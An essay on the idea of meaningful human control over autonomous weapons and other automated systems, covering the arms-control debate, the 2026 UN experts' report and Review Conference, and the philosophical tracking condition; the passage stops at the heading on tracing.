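# Meaningful human control: the tracking and tracing conditions, their measurement, and their rivals

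## The weapons debate and the question it raised

Meaningful human control is a standard that requires people to keep the kind of control over an automated system that leaves them responsible for what it does. A small British organisation introduced the phrase in 2013 in the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other machines that act without waiting for an instruction. Nearly everyone who uses the phrase agrees that having a human near the machine is not enough, but they disagree about what would be sufficient.

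### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense wrote a definition of this kind into its policy in 2012 and kept it in 2023 with one word removed (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The definition depends on what the machine does after activation, so it excludes a remotely piloted drone whose crew picks the target and fires, however sophisticated the aircraft, and can include a weapon with no artificial intelligence. The person operating an autonomous weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

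Similar wording has not brought agreement on what the term covers, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described its meaning as unsettled. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, first installed on a ship in 1980 to detect incoming missiles and shoot them down, shows why. The Navy has described it as performing the whole sequence from search to kill assessment autonomously, but *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classed it as merely automatic. The report used the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between an automatic machine, which runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and an autonomous one, which adjusts to an open setting.

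People in this field describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can fire only on that person's command. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can select and fire by itself while the person watches and can override it. If nobody has any input, the human is "out of the loop". The Pentagon's directive has a separate name for weapons with a human on the loop, but Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that it still counts them as autonomous weapons.

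These labels describe what control a person has over a weapon, but not whether the person is in a position to use it well. Israel's Iron Dome has a human in the loop. As Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, the system sends an operator a recommended response to an incoming rocket, and the operator must decide at once whether to give the command. With the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, the operator mostly has a veto. Peter W. Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, estimated that the operator has half a second to use it, and added that few operators are willing to overrule what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch stipulated that a weapon with a human on the loop counts as having the human out of the loop if supervision is limited enough. That seems reasonable, but it implies that the labels alone can't show whether a person has adequate control,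 and it leaves the threshold for adequate supervision undefined.

The point matters in practice because militaries are changing the role people play in their systems. Horowitz (2025) explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though US officials often speak as if it did. Bloomberg reported, in an article NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisions a shift from systems in which a human initiates the action to systems in which AI initiates it and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

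### Why "meaningful"

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, replied the following month. *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the minister's promise with a doctrine note that his ministry had issued in 2011. The note first described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a human, who then authorises the attack. According to the note, it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority, and this would be legal if the controlling system could be shown to weigh the principles of the laws of war correctly.

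The promise and the doctrine note are compatible only if "human control" means very little, and Article 36 recognized that it could. A pledge that doesn't define human control rules out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, even for the most independent machine anyone has proposed.

The group, Article 36, asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon in that setting. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The words "individual attacks" matter as much as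 "meaningful", because a commander could fully understand the general purpose of a month-long operation when approving it and still know nothing about the hundredth strike. Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for fresh consideration.

That November the group took the idea to diplomats in Geneva, where states discuss such weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group argued in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, 2013) that having a person in or on the loop does not by itself secure meaningful control. Article 36 (2015) later explained that for control to be meaningful, a person must do more than press a button in response to a computer's instruction.

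Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, gave the fullest explanation in a background paper (Article 36, 2016). He started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a human who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, without clarity or awareness about what is happening, does not have substantive control. He concluded that there must be some human control and that it must be substantial. "Meaningful" is a label for that threshold and leaves its location open. Moyes granted that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open. He preferred "meaningful" because it is broad and because it suggests human meaning, whereas the alternatives sound administrative or technical. He replied to critics who called the word vague that they had missed the point, because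 it was meant to show that something still needed defining.

This is a fair defence of a negotiating phrase, but it is less help to anyone who has to build or approve a weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that an undefined phrase could become a platitude that appears to resolve the problem while everyone means something different by it. By then the phrase was already a major theme of the UN talks, which in late 2026 had still not produced binding rules.

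### A button and a light

Horowitz and Scharre tried to pin the word down by asking what it excludes. They imagined a person sitting in a room whose job is to press a button every time a light bulb goes on. The person does so, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired the weapon, they said, yet human control over it is far from meaningful. (They credit the example to the philosopher Peter Asaro, and Article 36 had used a similar one.)

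Horowitz and Scharre argued that a person can rely on a machine for information and still have meaningful control. They gave another case, in which a fighter pilot fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target, the pilot may have only seconds to act, and a computer steers the missile after launch. They still counted this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. The person in the room lacks the information to make that judgment.

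The contrast is convincing at the extremes. In between, it depends on what the pilot does with those seconds. A pilot who has learned to trust the display and fires whenever it marks a target as hostile has become somewhat more like the person in the room with the light bulb, even though the cockpit and the chain of command have not changed.

### The responsibility gap

The usual argument for giving a weapon's operator control concerns what happens when the weapon hits the wrong target. Early in the Iraq War of 2003, the US Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft, killing the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre offered this as a real example of what they called an accountability gap. People had designed, tested, built and deployed the system, but Horowitz and Scharre argued that the human controller in such a case does not choose the target that the malfunctioning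 weapon strikes.

Human Rights Watch argued that blaming the programmers, the manufacturer or the commander for a death of this kind would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody can punish the machine. The programmers wrote general rules, perhaps years earlier, and never decided anything about this aircraft. The manufacturer delivered a product that the military tested and accepted. The commander who deployed it may have had every reason to expect it to work. Human Rights Watch added that when nobody can be held responsible, the law loses its power to deter such harms and the victims get no retribution.

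Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one fairly can be. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. He worried that the makers and operators of a learning machine can no longer predict what it will do, and so lose the control on which blame normally rests. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. The Patriot of 2003 was not a learning machine in Matthias's sense, which suggests that a gap could also open in a simpler way, when many people each hold a small part of the control and nobody holds enough.

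The definition excludes a pilot's death by lightning, because nobody ought to be responsible for it. It also excludes a case where a court fails to convict someone who deserved it, because that person is still responsible. It is therefore debatable whether the Patriot deaths involved a gap. If an operator had time and good grounds to doubt the machine, or a commander knew that it tended to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, then that person was to blame, and the only difficulty was establishing it. Some philosophers deny that such gaps ever arise.

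A legislature might try to close the gap by naming someone who must pay whenever a system does harm, and for some purposes this works. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that strict liability, under which a person owes compensation regardless of fault, requires only a fairly simple causal link to the event. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They argued that assigning criminal responsibility to people who lacked the control to deserve it is unfair to them, and that the charges may also be hard to uphold in court.

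Horowitz and Scharre listed controllability as a concern separate from responsibility, since a failing autonomous weapon might engage many wrong targets before anyone stops it. That would be a disaster even if an identified person accepted the blame.

### Presence, influence and responsible control

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish between being present, making a causal difference, and having the kind of control that makes a person responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven separated the three.

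Presence is the weakest. A person at the console may be able to affect some parts of the process but not the ones that matter most morally, or may have too little information or too few options to affect it sensibly. The C-RAM operator with half a second to object is present in this sense.

Making a causal difference is a stronger condition, but it is still not enough. The person who presses the button when the light goes on makes as large a difference as anyone could, since the weapon fires when, and only when, they press it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that even someone who contributes substantially and on purpose may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or may not be in a position to understand what the system can do. An exhausted supervisor might lack that capacity, for example, and one who has never learned how the machine recognises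 a target would lack that understanding.

Control that grounds responsibility needs these further things, and a person may have them without being present at the decisive moment. The sensor-fused shell, an existing weapon that Article 36 discussed in 2013, illustrates this. A commander chooses an area and launches the shell, and its sensors then search that area for a match for a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The shell strikes the first match it finds, which the commander doesn't choose and which might be a tractor or a school bus. But Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time short, the commander should be able to know what else is at risk there and decide accordingly. If so, this commander has a better claim to responsible control than the person who presses the button for every shot. The commander would lose that claim if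 the area were a province and the time a week.

On this description, the commander grasps the reasons for and against the attack. Philosophers use "reason" in two senses. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person believes they are acting on, as when a commander orders a strike because she believes a truck is carrying rockets. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action whether or not anyone acts on it. If the truck is in fact full of refugees, that is a normative reason against the strike even though she doesn't know it.

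There are four main positions on what control should require. Many campaigners and lawyers hold that a person must exercise judgement over each use of force, knowing enough about its circumstances to decide whether it is justified. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on guidance control, a theory of moral responsibility, and require that the system's behaviour follow the relevant human reasons and be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A more mathematical approach treats control as the capacity to influence what happens, a capacity that researchers can define precisely and try to calculate. Some critics think control is the wrong thing to require, partly because they doubt that the responsibility gap is real.

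## The view that a person must judge the use of force

People who hold this view also care about when the person decides. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. The operator must decide close enough to the strike that what they know about the target is still true when the weapon arrives.

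Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles over a district for six hours, searching for the signal of a certain type of air-defence radar, and dives on the first one it detects. At launch, the commander knows of one such radar, in an empty field. Four hours later, its crew has driven it into a schoolyard, and the drone finds it there. The commander may have decided carefully to use the drone, but nobody decided whether to attack a radar in a schoolyard. On Asaro and O'Connell's view, a person should have made that decision.

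### Why the decision should come late

Part of the case is legal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. For states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those precautions include calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. These assessments depend on the circumstances at a particular time and place. SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, shared the Red Cross's concern that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. In the drone example, the commander is four hours and several kilometres away from the consequences and doesn't know that they will affect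 a school.

Better sensors would weaken this argument, since a drone might one day recognise a school reliably and break off its attack. Asaro also has an argument that doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy, which he made in a 2012 article calling for a ban. He argued that the rules of war need interpretation in each case, so nobody can apply them the way a program applies the rules of chess. He compared killing in war with a trial, where due process entitles the accused to a human decision, and held that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. If he is right, it would be wrong to let a machine choose targets even if it always chose the ones a careful officer would have.

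This is a strong claim, and it is hard to say how much consideration it requires. An artillery crew shelling a trench kills people whom nobody has considered individually. Asaro could reply that an officer considered the trench. But the drone's commander could likewise say that he considered the district, so Asaro would need a further argument for why a trench is specific enough and a district is not.

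### What the operator has to do

A late decision can still be a bad one. In a 2016 chapter on the supervision of weapons, Noel Sharkey ranked five arrangements by how much thinking they leave to a person.

| Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|
| A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable |
| Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
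| Software picks a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| Software picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| Software picks a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejected approval even though a person who must approve every strike is in the loop by any definition. His reason was automation bias, the tendency of people who work with a computer to accept its answer and stop looking for evidence against it. He thought a veto was worse, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. The 1977 protocol requires soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to presume that he is. A veto reverses that presumption, because the attack proceeds if an unsure operator does nothing.

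Sharkey set demanding conditions for the arrangement he preferred. The operator must be aware of the target area at the time of the attack, including any changes since the planning. They must also take an active part, have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and be able to abort quickly. In the radar case, this requires live pictures of the schoolyard and a working radio link. An enemy with air defences will probably try to jam that link, which is one of the main reasons militaries want weapons that can work without it.

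The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 divide responsibility among more people. Their briefing paper for the 2016 UN talks, *Meaningful Human Control*, named four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. A person should act in time and be able to intervene in time. There should also be a framework for holding people accountable. The operator is mainly responsible for acting on the information, while engineers have to make the weapon predictable and institutions have to make accountability work. On this account, even an attentive operator lacks control if the drone is erratic or if the operator doesn't know about the school.

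Roff and Moyes did not specify how much of each element is enough, or whether more of one can make up for less of another. For example, a shell that nobody can call back after firing may be acceptable if it flies for only ten seconds. They also left open how far engineers could program aspects of human control into the weapon itself, and listed this among the issues for states to negotiate.

### Planning before launch

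Mark Roorda, a Dutch scholar of military law, argued in 2015 that control can be complete before the weapon is launched. He examined NATO's procedure for choosing and attacking targets. The commander first sets objectives and gives guidance. Staff then develop and check possible targets, and work out which weapons would achieve the intended effect with acceptable harm to civilians. The commander then decides and assigns forces. The assigned unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out, and staff assess the results.

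People apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions at several of these stages, mostly before launch. Roorda thought that if they can establish that a drone released over a given area for a given time will strike only lawful targets with acceptable side effects, the law leaves the operator nothing further to decide at the moment of impact. If they can't, they must choose another weapon or a narrower mission. On this reasoning, the mistake in the radar case was in the plan, because the staff knew that the radar could move, that people lived in the district and that six hours is a long time, and should have foreseen something like the schoolyard.

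*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) supports the legal part of this. It argues that the principle regulates how commanders use weapons, rather than the weapons themselves. On this reading, the principle can limit when and where commanders deploy an autonomous weapon, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, reviewed operations in which forces had used intelligence and reconnaissance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like before they attacked. The available data suggested that such efforts reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA concluded that human control over autonomous weapons would be most effective if exercised across the entire targeting process. The review is good evidence that planning saves lives, but much weaker evidence that planning can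 replace a human decision at the end, because CNA drew the lesson from conventional operations, in which people also decided when to fire.

Roorda's argument depends on how accurate the forecast is at launch. A staff can probably forecast what a weapon will meet in ten minutes over open sea, but forecasting six hours over a populated district is much harder, and some critics doubt that commanders can understand learning systems well enough to make the forecast at all. When the forecast is accurate, there is little practical reason to delay the decision, and the remaining argument for delay is Asaro's claim that a person must consider each killing whether or not it changes the outcome.

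### What the American wording leaves out

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Every part of that phrase is looser than its counterpart in the "meaningful human control over individual attacks" that Article 36 had asked for.

A person's judgement ends once they have decided, while their control lasts only as long as they can still change what happens. The drone's commander exercised judgement in the morning but had no control by the time the drone dived, while the person who fires whenever a light comes on has control of a sort but exercises no judgement. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, called "judgment" the more passive of the two words. US policy requires people to be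 involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and US officials explained in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon.

The directive still requires operators to have adequate training and a readable interface. Designers must ensure that the weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it otherwise breaks off or asks an operator for further input. But the schoolyard is inside the district and the fourth hour is within the six-hour limit, so nothing would make the drone stop unless its designers had also trained it to recognise schools.

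The other difference is between "each attack" and "the use of force". Roff and Moyes observed that people apply the phrase sometimes to the technology and sometimes to the wider situation in which armed forces use it. A single decision in the morning could cover the use of force over the whole patrol, which is why Article 36 had insisted on individual attacks.

Much then depends on where one attack ends. The law does not settle this neatly, because a single attack can include many shots. Moyes has argued that if militaries stretch the idea of an attack over larger areas and longer periods, people will make fewer and fewer of the legal judgements that the law expects of them. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook called the standard of meaningful human control useless and potentially harmful without refinement. He proposed testing each weapon by time, geography and discernment.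 In the radar case, limits on time and geography would have removed much of the room for error, because the commander would have had little to misjudge if the drone had searched one field for ten minutes.

### Control that varies with the weapon

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini agree with the Americans that no single level of control suits every weapon. Requiring full deliberation before every attack would force navies to switch off guns like the Phalanx, which must fire faster than a person can deliberate. But if good planning were always enough, the drone over the district would be acceptable whenever its use had been properly planned.

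Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, proposed a set of if-then rules instead. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part sets how much control a person must have, on a scale adapted from Sharkey's. The strict end of the scale applies by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. A military may use weaker control only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement. Unlike a drone searching a populated district, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles far from civilians is a natural candidate for the list.

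Whatever the level, they want a person who can prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, whom a court can hold responsible, and who makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property, since a machine is not a moral agent. An earlier working paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), separates the quality of the person's involvement, which depends on training and design, from the control privileges that only human operators should have.

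This is probably the most defensible version of the view, because it explains why a person might accept the ship's gun and reject the drone. But the exceptions need care, because the Patriot batteries of 2003 were also defensive weapons, and they shot down two piloted aircraft. The proposal also depends on states agreeing on a list of exceptions, and a state that already has the weapons has little reason to accept a strict default until its own weapons are on the list.

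### The experts' report of September 2026

States have tried to agree on their own wording. A group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument. A November 2024 draft included a prohibition on using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The chair later moved this requirement from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This suggested that the requirement might add something to existing law.

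The group adopted its report by consensus on 5 September 2026, though the official date was 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Delegations settled on the phrase "control and human judgment". When presenting the report the following week, in den Bosch described such control and judgment as necessary to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

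The agreed phrase does not include "meaningful", and its word order is deliberate. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. The phrase attaches it only to "judgment", so a government could argue that software or standing procedures may supply part of the control. Italy's delegate told the same session that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. On the evening of the adoption, Türkiye's delegate went further, stating in the United Nations transcript that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

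The chair's explanation of which weapons the report covers bears on what counts as a human decision about a target. He said that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a group of targets that personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The report covers weapons that choose within a class, so on this reading the drone that looks for any radar of a certain type is a lethal autonomous weapon, even though a commander chose the type.

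The text became weaker in the final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributed this to states including Russia and the United States, and reported that references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. The last four cover most of what Roff and Moyes had asked of the technology. The text kept a milder provision that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript records In den Bosch explaining on 3 September that he had changed an earlier version of this provision because understanding is difficult to ensure.

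Delegations disagreed about how much was left. Panama regretted losing practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and France listed limits on systems changing their own mission parameters among the missing elements. But the American delegate thought the paragraphs on control and human judgement reflected critical advances in the group's thinking.

### The Review Conference and the case for a treaty

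The convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that Russia's objections over procedure had also forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

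The conference closed in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drawing up an instrument and will recommend its legal form in 2028, Anews reported. The parties agreed to use "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The instrument could still be either a binding treaty or a non-binding document. One diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

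Austria's delegate argued for a treaty in September, saying that without legal clarity each country would develop its own interpretation and undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the questions that three years of talks had left open. Other supporters see an accountability gap. Some states want new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, In den Bosch told Reuters in a March report carried by ThePrint. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

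The Red Cross also wants rules about targets. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A lorry or a bridge becomes a military target only through its use or its place in the fighting, which is harder to determine from sensor data. The restriction would spare the operator some of the hardest judgements by keeping the weapon away from the cases that need them. It would not by itself have protected the school, because an air-defence radar is military by nature wherever its crew parks it.

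The United States and Russia reply that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate said in September that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. He added that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. He agreed that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. The American delegate asked for more time to work out how the existing rules apply, and for states to share their practices voluntarily.

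The American position is reasonable if Roorda is right, since the law would then already oblige commanders to judge an attack before launching it, and the remaining work would be to explain how. It is much weaker if Asaro is right, because a commander could follow every planning rule and still leave nobody to decide about the schoolyard. Russia's position is harder to defend on either view, because if each state may choose what counts as control, a government can accept the requirement without changing anything it does.

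## The view that a system must follow human reasons and answer to someone who understands it

Asaro and Roorda disagree about when a person has to decide on an attack, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began by asking what makes someone responsible for an action that involves no machine. They took an answer from the philosophy of free will, extended it to machines and organisations, and derived two conditions that a system must meet. They claimed only that both conditions are necessary, so a system could meet them and still not be under meaningful human control.

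### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven preferred compatibilism, the view that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete causal explanation. A machine can then be among the causes of an action while a person remains responsible for it. Libertarians about free will, by contrast, believe that people are responsible because they have a special power to act outside the ordinary chain of causes. No machine has that power, so a libertarian may conclude that handing a decision to a machine always removes human responsibility for it. Sceptics believe that nobody is ever responsible for anything, so on their view there is no responsibility for control to preserve.

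The theory they used comes from two American philosophers, Fischer and Ravizza. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza require what they call guidance control: the action must come from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons and that is the agent's own. The mechanism is whatever process actually led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a compulsion. It is moderately responsive if a person acting on it would regularly recognise strong reasons to do something else, and would act on such a reason in at least some possible situation. These imagined situations only show what the actual mechanism is like. The person need not have been able to bring any of them about, so someone with no real alternative may still have had guidance control.

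Guidance control can fail because the mechanism does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the example of an agoraphobic who could rescue somebody in the street at little risk. He agrees that he should, but his fear keeps him indoors. Fischer and Ravizza, who developed the theory, would probably have chosen a different example. In *Replies* (2000), they discussed Fred, a character the philosopher Alfred Mele invented as an objection to their view. Fred has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if the house caught fire. Fischer and Ravizza judged him morally responsible for staying in, because his urge is strong but not irresistible, but added that they would not be inclined to blame him. Their own example of lost control is a person with an irresistible urge.

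This difference matters for weapons. A drone might detect schools, hospitals and homes and strike beside them anyway, but break off if it detected that it was diving at its own side's headquarters. Like Fred, it would respond to one extreme reason. Few people would call such a drone controlled, so meaningful human control seems to require more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza thought responsibility required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary of the theory sets a higher standard by requiring the right response in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.

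A mechanism can also respond to reasons without being the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza discussed Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have secretly implanted a very strong desire to be violent. She meets a friend for coffee and hits her. Judith would have resisted the desire if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so she is about as responsive to reasons as Fred. Fischer and Ravizza held that Fred is responsible for what he does but Judith isn't. Fred may not be at fault for his phobia, but it developed in a way that makes it plausible to call the mechanism his own, whereas the scientists implanted Judith's desire.

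In their theory, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, they must see that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects, and they must base both beliefs appropriately on their evidence. Judith could do this later if she found out about the implant and accepted her new desires. From then on, she would be responsible for acting on them.

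### From one mind to many people and machines

Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly relied on a random mechanism. Others may hold them to account for the outcome, and blaming the coin is no defence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used this example to illustrate ownership, but it also shows how a decision mechanism could include an object outside the person's head.

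Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based the general claim on the extended mind, an idea that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. It holds that a person's thinking can consist partly of tools and surroundings, as well as events in the brain. If so, an autonomous weapon can be part of the mechanism through which people carry out an attack, along with the operators and their displays. The two halves of guidance control then apply to the people, displays and weapon together. This does not require the weapon to think, and they pointed out that their account does not require a machine to have any general capacity for moral understanding.

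### Tracking

To say what responsiveness means for such an arrangement, they turned to a theory of knowledge. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person S knows a claim p if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Lines 3 and 4 exclude lucky guesses. Suppose a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. She goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving at match point, switches off and concludes that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. When play resumed, Federer won again. Her belief is true and she had a good reason for it, but she didn't know that he had won. She fails line 3 because if Federer had lost this year, she would still have seen the old match point and believed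 that he had won.

As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* entry explains, lines 3 and 4 are counterfactual conditionals, not the material conditionals of elementary logic. A material conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If line 3 were a material conditional, it would be true of the viewer simply because Federer did win, and it would exclude nothing. Philosophers instead consider the situations where p is false that are otherwise most like the actual one, and ask what S would believe there using the same method.

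Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the tracking condition to a weapon in two parts. First, the weapon must follow the facts. If a commander relies on a drone to find out whether children are near a target, the drone must register children if they are there and must not register them if they aren't. Second, the weapon must follow reasons, so that its behavior would change if the relevant people's reasons for and against the attack changed. Their example replaces the children with young men carrying explosives, who might be a lawful target.

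That illustration changes the facts and the reasons together, so it is hard to tell them apart. Suppose the radar stays in its empty field all day, but the commander's government agrees to a ceasefire at noon. The reasons for striking have gone, although nothing the drone's sensors can detect has changed. If the drone dives at two o'clock, it has followed the facts without following the reasons. The opposite failure would occur if a drone had a sound rule against striking near schools but broke it because its software misclassified a playground as a car park.

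The tracking condition for meaningful human control requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many models, devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required the reasons to be human but left open whose reasons count and how reliable the response must be. They compared a system that fails the condition to a person acting under a powerful drug or a phobia, whose mind still causes the behaviour but lacks the rational control that makes someone responsible.

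### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can give the right answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example is a program that distinguishes wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow. They said it classified every new picture correctly before someone noticed how it worked, but the original experiment was different.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people recognise one. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On a further 60 photographs, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers then showed people ten of its predictions, all correct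 except those for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. When people also saw explanations of the predictions, their trust in the classifier dropped substantially, though the researchers acknowledged that their sample was small.

The real experiment supports the philosophical point at least as well as the retelling. The program got eight out of ten photographs right, but its mistakes show that it would call a husky a wolf if the husky stood in snow, so it fails the counterfactual test. If the researchers had tested it only on wolves in snow and huskies on grass, it would have scored ten out of ten and still failed the counterfactual test. To track wolves, a program has to give the right answer across a wide variety of possible backgrounds, including ones missing from its test photographs.

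This is probably why the tracking condition includes the words "demonstrably and verifiably". A military that knows only how often a targeting program was right in trials doesn't know whether the program was responding to the combat vehicles or to something that usually appeared beside them. To find out, the military would have to vary the surroundings deliberately or identify which parts of the image produce the answer, as Ribeiro and his colleagues did.

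Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, Aizenberg and colleagues later used a thermometer to explain tracking in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*. The mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes. Likewise, a system must ignore irrelevant changes as well as respond to relevant ones, and the snow classifier does neither.

Tracking also depends on what the people using a device know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank contains. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error and can correct for it, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. This fits their decision to apply the tracking condition to people and equipment together, and it means that a weapon could stop being under meaningful human control because its staff changed.

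### Tracing

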